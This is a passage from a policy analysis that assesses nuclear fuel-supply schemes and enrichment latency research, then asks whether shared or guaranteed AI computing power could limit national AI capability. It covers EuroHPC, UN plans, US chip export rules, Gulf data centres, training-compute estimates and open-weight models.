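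Undercutting by rival suppliers therefore explains why the gold standard did not spread, but little else in the table. It cannot explain why the fuel bank has no customers, since the bank asks buyers for no concession that a rival could waive. More recently, the change has come from the United States itself, which reversed its position on South Korean enrichment in 2025. South Korea had argued that enriching fuel for the reactors it builds at home and abroad would also benefit its American partners, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*.

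### States that wanted the capability itself

A fuel guarantee offers little to a government that wants the option of building a bomb. It is hard to know how many governments have wanted that option, but there are figures on the enrichment and reprocessing plants that governments built. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 241 such plants in 31 countries on which construction began between 1939 and 2012, though the released data (Fuhrmann, *Nuclear Latency Dataset*) have 253. Fuhrmann and Tkach searched the records of all 69 countries that had operated a research reactor, and required at least two independent sources for each plant. About 40% of the plants were laboratory facilities and only 30% were commercial.

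Some 60% of the plants had a military purpose at some time, and 22 of the 31 countries built at least one such plant. Ten of the 31 went on to make nuclear weapons, but at least 12 of the other 21 had built a plant with a military purpose. A plant counts as military if the armed forces helped build or run it, so the figure includes some countries whose wish for a bomb is in doubt. It also leaves out any hedging within a civil programme by countries such as Japan. Many of the plants were built before there was much of a fuel market. Still, a large share of the states that have acquired this technology had aims that guaranteed reactor fuel would not have met.

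A government that wants a bomb may pursue one without power reactors, and none of the schemes in the table offers anything to a state that does. Miller cites the physicist Scott Kemp, who found that a country with modest technical skills could build centrifuges by itself, and that most countries that did so escaped detection while building them. Iraq acquired much of its enrichment technology in secret after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. A 1983 CIA assessment had expected Iraq to depend on a large foreign reactor, preferably one for power, and found no identifiable weapons programme.

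Researchers disagree about whether latency is worth having. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, a book chapter, describes three ways a state without nuclear weapons could use latency to discourage an attack. The state could threaten to build weapons in response, threaten a delayed nuclear strike, or leave its enemies in doubt about what it already has. Fuhrmann and Tkach tested the general idea on pairs of states in each year from 1945 to 2000. Controlling for nuclear weapons and other factors, they found that states with at least one working plant were nearly 40% less likely to become the target of a military dispute. They call this result preliminary, and they counted a state as latent even if it had only a single laboratory.

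Mehta and Whitlark, in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, found nearly the opposite. They compared measures of latency with a range of military and bargaining outcomes and concluded that latency "invites coercion without producing deterrence". Latent states were no less likely to be targets of violent disputes, and the United States was more likely to impose sanctions on them. The two studies may disagree partly because they counted different things. Fuhrmann and Tkach included threats and displays of force, so latency might discourage these and still fail to prevent an attack. Mehta and Whitlark expected latency to do Iran more harm than good after the 2015 deal. The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026 fit that forecast, though by then Iran had uranium enriched to 60%, which goes far beyond ordinary latency.

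States can also bargain with latency. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a state can use the threat of proliferation to win concessions from Washington, and that a middling capability works best, because a state with too little has nothing to trade and one with too much also loses leverage. If he is right, some states would give up latency in return for large enough concessions, but reactor fuel alone is probably not enough. Larger offers, however, reward states for starting a programme. The UAE gave up enrichment before it had any, while Iran's centrifuges led to offers of reactors and sanctions relief, but also to bombing.

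This explanation fits Iran best, and it probably fits part of Saudi Arabia's position, since the crown prince has linked a possible Saudi bomb to an Iranian one. It fits Canada and Australia badly. Governments that treat every refusal as proof of a hidden motive can also use this explanation as an excuse for not making a better offer.

### What the statistics can say about remedies

Miller examined whether countries with nuclear power are more likely to seek weapons. He compared countries year by year from 1954 to 2000, counting a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor in operation or under construction. The yearly chance of starting a weapons programme was 0.51% in countries with an energy programme and 0.20% in the others, but these rates are based on only about four cases in the first group and eleven in the second. If only operating reactors count, the order reverses,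 with 0.17% in the first group and 0.25% in the second, and the 0.17% is based on a single country, Argentina.

He then ran nine regressions with different measures and controls. None found a statistically significant effect of energy programmes, and seven gave a negative estimate. In one regression with a positive estimate, which controlled for wealth and industry, an energy programme raised the odds of seeking weapons by 40%, while industrial capacity multiplied them by seven. Nuclear power also did not clearly help states that sought the bomb to get it. Since 1954, four of the nine weapons programmes in countries with nuclear power have produced a weapon, compared with three of the eight elsewhere. If North Korea counts as a country with nuclear power, which is debatable, the figures become five of ten and two of seven.

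Miller accepts that nuclear power makes a bomb technically easier to build, but he thinks political effects offset this. Reactors attract the attention of inspectors and intelligence agencies, and a country that imports its fuel has more to lose from sanctions. His results support the bargain behind most of the schemes, which is to supply reactors and fuel while discouraging enrichment. His study did not test enrichment plants separately, so it offers no direct evidence about them, and he treats them as more suspicious than reactors.

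If, as he argues, the risk of losing imported fuel restrains governments, an unconditional fuel guarantee would remove part of that restraint. This is a good reason for the IAEA bank to turn away a state with an open safeguards case, despite the G-77's objection. No design can fully satisfy both sides, because one is reassured by the threat of a fuel cutoff and the other wants that threat removed.

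None of these studies tested whether offering fuel, or a share in a plant, changes what a state does. Simply comparing states that accepted such offers with states that refused would make the schemes look more effective than they are, because states with little wish to enrich accept most easily. There are also too few cases to correct much for this statistically. The data are more informative about technology. Twenty-seven of Fuhrmann and Tkach's 31 countries had state-approved foreign help with at least one plant, so withholding it could plausibly have slowed many of them. Only 20 of the 241 plants had owners from more than one country, and 16 of those were in Europe or operated by Urenco, so the sample is too narrow to show how joint ownership would work in the Middle East.

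### Whether low uptake means failure

Supporters of the schemes can point out that the spread of enrichment they feared has not happened. In Fuhrmann and Tkach's data, the number of countries with working enrichment or reprocessing plants stayed roughly constant from the early 1970s to 2012, when the data end. The number of plants peaked in 1987, when 22 countries were operating 99 of them. Many governments have since built or planned reactors without a fuel plant of their own. The number of states that signed up hardly matters if the aim was to keep the number of enrichers low.

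This is a fair answer to anyone who judges the schemes by counting members or withdrawals, and it extends to all of them the point that supporters make about the fuel bank as insurance. But it does not follow that the schemes kept the number of states with latent capability low. That number began to level off before Eurodif or Urenco could supply much fuel, and some thirty years before Bush's proposal or Nunn's offer to the IAEA. The NPT, American alliances, restraint by exporters and cheap enrichment on the market are all better explanations. The later schemes may have helped keep the number low, though it is difficult to find a state that would have acquired the capability without them.

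An average also hides the few cases that matter most. Iran's enrichment barely changes the total, but its consequences have already included a war. The schemes should be judged mainly on their effect on states close to a decision, and they have achieved little there. The current level may not last either. Whitlark and Mehta (2019) thought latency would probably spread in the coming years because the non-proliferation system permits the technology behind it, and American policy towards South Korea and Saudi Arabia has since moved in that direction.

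### The framework of Mintz and Sharp

In *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks* (July 2026), Mintz and Sharp start from a contradiction in that policy. The Trump administration has used force to prevent enrichment in Iran but has shown tolerance for it in South Korea and Saudi Arabia. It also wants many more customers, and an executive order of May 2025 calls for at least 19 new 123 agreements by the end of 2028, in addition to the 26 in force. Mintz and Sharp think the new agreements could strengthen non-proliferation standards, but fear that negotiators short of time will relax the American position on enrichment to get them signed.

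Their framework is meant to supply more nuclear energy without giving more countries access to enrichment technology. According to the summary that Marlin (2026) posted on a forum for nuclear workers, it combines active nuclear trade, new ways of sharing fuel and tougher international safeguards. The summary also mentions that broader economic incentives might dissuade partners from enriching. Sharp (2026) applied the same concern to the Saudi agreement in September, arguing in *Key Questions to Prevent Enrichment and Verify Compliance* that Congress had to decide whether the agreement's precautions were adequate.

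Fuel sharing is the oldest part of these proposals, and judging by its record so far, it will do little by itself. It would have a better chance of working if it included finished fuel assemblies, which a customer can load into a reactor, and used more than one supplier. The broader incentives are more promising because they could appeal to a government that cares more about money, status or protection than about uranium. Tougher safeguards would improve the odds of finding a secret plant, which would help even where persuasion failed.

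The framework's main advantage may be its timing. The United States would make its offer while a country was choosing its first reactors and had no centrifuges, staff or sunk costs to defend. The UAE was in that position in 2008, but Iran has not been for two decades. However, new partners will know the terms of the Saudi agreement and can reasonably ask for the same.

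## Shared computing power: what has been built and proposed

People who want to limit who can build the most powerful AI systems often borrow from nuclear policy. Their counterpart to enriched uranium is compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Governments already share compute or sell it to one another on conditions. Most of these schemes serve research or industrial policy, and none is known to require participants to stop developing their own AI, the closest equivalent to a promise not to enrich. Only some proposals for a single international developer would require this.

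| Scheme | Owner of the machines | Who gets access | Main conditions | Must participants give up their own AI development? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European public supercomputers | The EU and host countries | Researchers and companies in member and associated countries | A successful application, with limits on time | No | Operating |
| UN network and global fund | Centres in member states; undecided for the fund | Mainly developing countries | None settled | No | Network launched, fund still a proposal |
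| US diffusion rule of 2025 | The buyers of the chips | Most countries, on different terms | Safety and security measures | No | Never enforced, now rescinded |
| Data centres in the UAE | Emirati and American companies | Approved companies and government agencies | Preventing diversion, investment in the United States | No | Special access for two Emirati companies until April 2027 |
| Data centres in Saudi Arabia | A state-backed company, Humain | Humain and its customers | A US licence | No | Licence in force, but revocable |
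| Single international developer, proposed in 2023 | The consortium | Member states share the benefits | A ban on rival projects | Yes | Not adopted |

### Why policy writers compare compute with uranium

Developers train a large AI model on thousands of specialised chips that run together in a data centre for weeks or months. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares one of these chips to a centrifuge and the data centre to an enrichment plant. In both cases a state needs many machines that are hard to make, and governments can try to control who gets them.

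Chips are easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI, because they have to be physically shipped, while data and algorithms can be copied and sent anywhere. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments could therefore track advanced AI chips and stop smuggling, and proposes treating the chips like enriched uranium. The largest data centres are also expensive and hard to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of an Amazon site that draws 960 megawatts from a nuclear power station, about the output of one large reactor.

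Regulators can also count compute, much as they use separative work units to describe an enrichment plant. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses chip exports, rates each type of chip by its total processing performance and adds up the ratings of all the chips in a data centre. A total of 12 million equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), so each H100 counts for roughly 16,000.

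The chip supply chain has very few suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that a single company handles some steps, which may make compute easier to control than uranium. But it warns that the technical methods used to monitor uranium would not work on chips, and that the nuclear rules took decades and several crises to develop.

### Europe's public supercomputers

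The largest scheme for sharing supercomputers between countries is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a public body through which the EU and participating countries buy them together. IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) listed machines in Portugal, Spain, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg, Czechia and Slovenia. EuroHPC allocates 35% of the time on its smaller systems and up to 50% on the larger ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*. The host countries and their partners control the rest.

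Since 2024 EuroHPC has added "AI factories", which are supercomputing centres with machines and expert staff for AI work. AlgeriaTech News counted 19 of them in April 2026. Researchers, public authorities and companies can apply to use them if they are based in the EU or in a country associated with its research programmes. Small AI companies pay nothing. Up to 30% of EuroHPC's share of computing time goes to industry, or at most 15% of the total time on any machine.

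Companies have three ways to apply. Beginners can get a small allocation within two working days, first come, first served. The next level, described in EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories*, offers up to 50,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour) over at most three months, enough to run about 23 chips continuously. The third level is for larger projects, which can run for up to a year. On MareNostrum 5 in Spain, such a project can use at most 339,000 GPU hours a month, or about 460 chips running continuously, according to a copy of the call published by Granted AI.

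These allocations suit a university group or start-up adapting an existing model, but are much too small for a company trying to match the leading American developers. The EU wants to fill that gap with "gigafactories" of more than 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and has drawn up tender specifications for them.

Countries that participate in EuroHPC can build as many computers of their own as they like, and several do. EuroHPC resembles Urenco in its joint public ownership, but its partners have not learned to make AI chips, the most important part of the machines, and still have to buy them from American companies.

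### The United Nations plans

Most countries have no comparable machines. In July 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China had 15%, according to Black Engineer's *Global AI Governance Takes Center Stage*. All other countries, including those in Europe, shared the remaining 10%.

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI proposed a network to provide computing resources and data to researchers around the world, and a global fund to invest in compute and models (Capacity Media, *UN experts propose global AI framework to foster equitable development*, 2024). UN member states then asked the secretary-general for options to fund AI capacity building through voluntary contributions. In his July 2025 report, he aimed to give every country a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" (Digital Watch,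 *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, 2025), but he didn't ask countries to stop at that minimum.

Progress since then has been slow. In February 2026 Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, which he called less than 1% of one technology company's yearly revenue (UN News (2026)). That is twenty times what donors pledged for the IAEA fuel bank, but only five or six times a single loan that Core42, an Emirati compute company, raised that June. The fund has no known donors, and in July Guterres was still promising to present recommendations for it, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

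The network started that month in Geneva, after more than 20 countries, including China, nominated centres. Its stated purpose is to help countries develop expertise and share knowledge. This is less than the advisory body wanted, because a country can send its researchers for training and still have nothing to run their models on. A separate partnership between the UN Development Programme and GSMA, the mobile operators' association, gives priority to compute. *UNDP and GSMA Partner on African AI* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the two signed it in October 2026 to support AI in Africa.

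### American supply on conditions

The United States has more to offer, because its companies design most of the chips that other countries want. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (July 2024) argued that the United States and its democratic allies should use their lead in AI to advance global security and prosperity. He modeled his plan on "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which Eisenhower proposed the IAEA. No government is known to have adopted the plan.

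A year later CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, came closer to the reasoning behind fuel guarantees. It advised the US government to give other countries access to useful AI applications, partly to "reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute", meaning national machines powerful enough to train the most advanced models. It did not propose requiring countries to renounce anything.

The Biden administration had already tried to set conditions for almost the whole world with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which divided countries into three groups. A small group of close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, remained cut off. Buyers in the third group, which covered most of the world, could get large numbers of chips if they accepted safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's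 *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* (2025). They could also place small orders without a licence, with a limit equivalent to more than 1,500 H100s.

Like Bush's 2004 proposal, the rule divided countries into insiders and customers, and it drew similar complaints from American allies. But it required less of the customers, because a country in the middle group could train any model on the chips it was allowed to buy.

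The rule never took effect in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and foreign governments, and formally rescinded most of it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The replacement is aimed mainly at China. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been renting them in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence to send chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Even the largest monthly allocation on MareNostrum 5 would fall below that threshold. If a foreign data centre will not give enough information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know it is breaking the rule. The United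 States also now requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion, but exempts American companies that report their shipments.

The new rule gives Washington a say over how foreign owners use their chips after the sale, much as a 123 agreement does for nuclear material. BIS (2026) says this brings remote access into line with the existing controls on shipping chips. The legal basis is less secure than for nuclear exports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its powers, which Congress never passed.

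### Data centres in the UAE and Saudi Arabia

The United States has made its most generous arrangement with the UAE, which also accepted the strictest nuclear terms in 2009. The two governments agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025. In July 2026 BIS let approved recipients in the UAE import advanced chips without a licence. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), these recipients include Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, among them Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon. They also include G42, the main Emirati AI company, and Core42, but only for 270 days. Other buyers in the UAE still need a licence.

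G42 and Core42 will lose their status on 6 April 2027 unless they successfully apply to keep it or become "U.S. companies", a term the rule does not define. June Park, a political economist, says in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) that they might have to move their headquarters, accept an American parent or change their shareholders. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. Unlike in the nuclear agreement, the UAE could keep the technology on its soil but give up control of the company that runs it.

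The UAE has also promised to match its data centres at home with investment in American ones and to stop sensitive technology from reaching others. It is hard to say how much these promises mattered. The same newspaper report links the change to Emirati help in the war against Iran, including dozens of airstrikes. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, think it is unclear what the United States got in return. Democrats have asked whether an Emirati investment of $500 million in the Trump family's cryptocurrency company influenced the approvals. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

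Saudi Arabia has done less well with chips than with nuclear terms. In 2025 the United States approved its state-backed company Humain and the UAE's G42 for the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. That is more than 70 times the number a project can use on MareNostrum 5, and the chips are newer. But Humain depends on a licence that Washington can revoke for a particular product or user. Park suggests that the UAE's closer defence ties and its cooperation with a resident American export control officer may explain the difference.

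Both countries could still lose access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. On 20 November 2026 Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American technology companies that build AI data centres abroad, but gave no details, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. Earlier that month Democrats had won Congress, after promising to investigate the Emirati deal if they did.

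The machines are also exposed to attack. Strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and in September the company said it could not restore data held only in one of its zones there. Some Gulf officials are therefore considering "digital embassies", small data centres on foreign soil that remain under the owner's laws. Estonia has kept copies of government databases in Luxembourg this way since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian permission. No Gulf state has one yet. A host would have to accept computers it could not inspect, and might be more reluctant to do so for AI training than for a backup of public records.

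### Proposals for a single developer

The most ambitious proposals would centralise AI development itself. In October 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed making an international body the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Member states would jointly support the consortium, ban all other advanced AI development and share the benefits fairly. They could still build narrow systems for particular tasks.

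*Taking control* (2023) proposed adding a global limit on compute, so that the consortium could work on safety without having to race anyone. The consortium's staff would need security clearances and would work in closed facilities on an isolated network, with strict rules on access. The plan resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946 and goes further than Eurodif or the Angarsk centre, which left other countries free to enrich uranium.

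Members would thus make the kind of renunciation that the other compute schemes avoid. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would accept a ban and how to enforce it. The nuclear proposals most often failed on those points, so the paper describes what the consortium would do once it existed but gives little guidance on how to create it.

Later versions start with fewer countries or put off the hardest decisions. In April 2025, *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposed that the two leading countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory instead of racing each other. That July, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combined national regulation with an international inspection agency, a treaty on chips and an American-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI. It argues that governments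 need not commit to the agency or the treaty soon, because the United States and its allies will probably tighten their export controls anyway and could later use them to support an agreement. No government has set up any such joint developer. The export controls have changed several times since, but mainly to keep chips from China and reward partners such as the UAE.

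## Whether shared computing power could limit national AI capability

Shared compute would limit national AI capability if access to it reduced countries' demand for their own machines, as CNAS hoped. The comparison with fuel guarantees works better for the use of a model that someone else runs than for time on the machines, because machine time gives a country most of what it needs to train a powerful model.

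### What guaranteed access is supposed to achieve

Suppose the leading AI countries guaranteed every government as much computing power as its universities, hospitals and companies could use, at a fair price and on terms that no supplier could change during a dispute. A country would have no civilian reason to build a data centre large enough to train a frontier model (one close to the most capable in existence). If it built one anyway, other governments could infer that it wanted military capability or freedom from outside control, and could respond before it had trained a model.

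*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) makes a commercial version of the first half of this argument. It argues that when developers can easily rent American computing power through the cloud, they rely more on American software and are less inclined to develop their own with less US oversight.

The second half, about intent, is weaker. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) lists India, Britain and Japan among the countries exploring more computing capacity of their own. Britain and Japan are American allies whose companies can already rent from American providers, and few people would treat a British data centre as a sign of hostile plans. An enrichment plant makes little besides reactor fuel or bomb material, while a large data centre can run chatbots, forecast the weather or search for new drugs. O'Keefe accepts that AI chips have far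 more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. A guarantee would have to cover nearly all of these uses before a new data centre looked suspicious.

### Matching the parts

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both cited the IAEA as a model for governing AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Applying fuel guarantees to AI requires a more detailed comparison.

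| Nuclear energy | AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium | Computing hours | Hours can train a frontier model without any further plant |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | A data centre has many ordinary uses |
| Centrifuge factory | Chip factory | Far fewer companies can make the chips |
| Weapons-grade uranium | The weights of a frontier model | Anyone who has the weights can copy them |
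| Safeguards | Checks on workloads | Computing leaves no radioactive trace, and the checks can expose secrets |
| Fuel in storage | None | Nobody can store computing hours |

(A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Whoever has them can run the model.)

The counterpart of an enrichment plant could be a data centre or a chip factory. Hardly any country could build a factory for advanced chips, so most would give up nothing by promising not to, and the promise would not change what they can do. A scheme that limits national capability therefore has to cover large data centres. Many countries already have data centres and would lose a lot by giving them up, which makes this much harder than renouncing a centrifuge plant they have never had.

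The first row of the table is also doubtful. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares enriched uranium with a trained model, and the level of enrichment with the model's level of capability. On that reading, computing hours correspond to separative work. A bank of computing hours would then be like an enrichment plant that rents out its centrifuges and lets each customer choose the level of enrichment. The closest equivalent to reactor fuel would be a trained model of limited capability.

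### How much compute a frontier model needs

A country that buys 4% reactor fuel still has to do about a third of the enrichment work to reach weapons grade, and it needs a plant to do it. With compute there is no such remaining step. Suppose a country gets the use of 10,000 AI chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of the theoretical speed, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development. At 40%, the total is:

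10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it rates this estimate as low-precision. The 10,000 chips could do that much computation in 61 days, and even at 30% of their theoretical speed they would exceed it within the 90 days. The country would still need data, skilled engineers and knowledge of training methods. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) points out that compute is of limited use without them. But a country can hire engineers, and much of the data and knowledge is published, whereas a buyer of reactor fuel would have to build or seize an enrichment plant to make weapons-grade uranium.

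GPT-4 is no longer near the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, enough to keep the example cluster of 10,000 chips busy for more than three and a half years. In December 2025, Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, while the example cluster could complete half of one. A guarantor could therefore offer 10,000 chips without helping a customer match the leading developers, which would be a sufficient limit if only the most powerful models are a concern.

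### Cheaper training and open weights

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score, and the estimates below pair that score with training compute.

| Model | Released | Training compute | Capability score | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 126 | 61 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP (speculative) | 150 | 191 days |
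| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 146 | 12 days |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 148 | 17 days |

DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's compute and scored 20 points higher. Kimi K2.5, released less than six months after GPT-5, came within two points of it with about a tenth of the estimated compute. A newcomer would probably need more compute than this, because developers also use compute for experiments and failed runs. Dennis and colleagues add that making good artificial training data first requires access to a powerful model.

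Even so, public schemes already lend enough computing power for a run of this size. A project with the largest monthly allocation on Spain's MareNostrum 5 would get about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year if the machine's chips ran at the speed assumed above, slightly more than the estimate for Kimi K2.5. The resulting model would be well behind the frontier when it was finished, but far better than GPT-4.

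A country may not need to train its own models, because it can download open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its scale. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap also varies by skill, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, cautions that such comparisons are incomplete because they test models in simple, standard setups and not with the software tools that developers train them to use.

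A lag of several months would hardly matter to most ministries or hospitals. For them, open weights weaken the civilian case for a national training programme more than a promise of computing hours would. But open weights also undermine any attempt to limit capability by controlling compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* finds no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of weights. Weapon designs have often leaked without leading to a bomb, because whoever obtained them still lacked the fissile material. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product, and needs much less compute to run it than it took to train.

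The same paper concludes that controls on compute may affect when, but not whether, others gain a capability. Nuclear controls also mostly delay proliferation, but enriching uranium to 90% takes as much separative work today as in 1970, while the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year. *Superintelligence Strategy* responds that compute is still the dominant factor in AI performance. That is a good argument about the frontier, where the leaders also benefit from more efficient methods and have more chips to use them on. It is less reassuring about any fixed dangerous capability, such as helping to design a pathogen, because models trained with less compute would reach it later.

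### Checking what customers compute

A cloud provider can count a customer's chips and hours precisely, and thousands of linked chips running for weeks would stand out. Telling what the customer is computing is much harder. Current methods of monitoring workloads are probably too intrusive to use between countries, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, because they could reveal commercial or military secrets. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample without learning much else about the country.

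A simple limit on quantity avoids this problem but soon goes out of date. The new American rule on remote access sets its limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 750 H100s could do the training computation for Kimi K2.5 in a little over seven months. Lowering the limit would catch many ordinary users. Fixed thresholds for training compute have the opposite difficulty, according to Epoch AI, because as spending grows, regulators must either deal with a growing number of models or raise the threshold.

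Special hardware might eventually allow more precise checks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips with built-in devices that could enforce an agreed limit or confirm that nobody was training frontier models outside a shared project. The paper warns that capability could still rise under a cap on compute as algorithms improve. Capping capability directly would require tests that a determined developer could not cheat, and the paper considers such tests technically quite difficult to design.

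### Computing hours or a hosted model

Instead of lending machines, a supplier could run a model itself and let other countries use it over the internet. Users of such a hosted model send questions or tasks and receive the results, while the weights stay with the supplier. This resembles selling electricity from a reactor instead of selling the fuel.

| | Computing hours | Hosted model | Copy of the weights |
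|---|---|---|---|
| What the user receives | Time on the machines | The model's answers | The model itself |
| Can it be used to train a frontier model? | Yes, with enough hours | Not directly, though the answers can help train an imitation | No, but the user can adapt the model it has |
| What happens after a cut-off | Unfinished work stops, but the user keeps any weights it has downloaded | The service stops | The user can continue on any suitable machine |

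The hosted model is clearly better for limiting national capability. It would meet most civilian needs, and a country that broke the agreement would keep little. O'Keefe considers this essential, because an agreement becomes unstable if a member can defect and keep the shared chips or weights.

Customers can also do less with a hosted model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that companies may limit access to their models to prevent imitation, which could rule out socially valuable uses that need deeper access. Dennis and colleagues add that developers optimise most leading models for English speakers. Customers could deal with some of these problems by adapting a model under the supplier's supervision, but they would be reluctant to send tax records or military plans to a foreign company's computers. CNAS recommends technical methods that protect privacy to address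 such concerns, but these would not stop the supplier from ending the service.

### Cut-offs

A reactor whose supplier stops deliveries can run on the fuel already inside it until the next refuelling, and the IAEA's reserve could add about three years. A cloud provider, by contrast, can block a customer immediately, in the middle of a training run or while a hospital is using the system.

Dennis and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage of cloud computing, because the provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. They also warn that powerful states could use shared benefits to pressure weaker ones. Both points are right, and they explain why the supplier and the customer would value the arrangement so differently. The customer could protect itself by keeping chips at home, but that would give it the national data centre the scheme was meant to make unnecessary.

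### Why states might refuse

States' reasons for staying out of the nuclear schemes apply unevenly to compute. One reason, the existence of a reliable commercial market, holds for ordinary amounts of compute, so guaranteeing those would add little. The market is less dependable for large amounts. *The Epoch Brief* reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply, and Washington can refuse or revoke chip licences. A compute guarantee would therefore be worth more to a country with large needs than a fuel guarantee. Unfortunately, a country also needs a large supply of computing hours to train a frontier model.

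The argument about rights has less legal force for compute than for nuclear energy. No treaty gives states a right to compute, as Article IV of the NPT does for peaceful nuclear energy, and states have not given up a weapon in exchange for it. But governments may feel just as strongly about access to compute. Dennis and colleagues list technological self-determination as one of the three main motives for sharing the benefits of AI, and a country with that motive would gain little from a scheme that required it to stop developing its own AI.

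Unequal treatment would be a bigger obstacle than it was for enrichment. The United States and China already have most of the world's AI compute, and they would presumably keep building while asking others to stop. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that countries without frontier models or the hardware to train them will have to choose between dependency and weakness. CNAS recommends safeguards to prevent countries that host American-backed data centres from overtaking the United States in compute. This aim is understandable for the United States, but other governments would find it hard to accept as a principle.

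Competition among suppliers affects chips and models differently. Few companies can make advanced chips, so their governments could restrict sales more easily than exporters of nuclear equipment can. Models are harder to restrict because Chinese developers give away weights that are only months behind the frontier. A country that disliked American conditions could use these models without getting Chinese chips. China also offers cooperation on its own terms. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute.

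The most serious problem is probably that governments may want the AI capability itself. Fuel guarantees depend on a difference between governments that want electricity and those that want the option of a bomb. The same AI model, however, can write software, speed up research and help plan a military operation. A government that wants a frontier model for economic reasons can also gain military capability from it, so refusing shared compute would reveal much less about its intentions than refusing reactor fuel would.

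### The best replies

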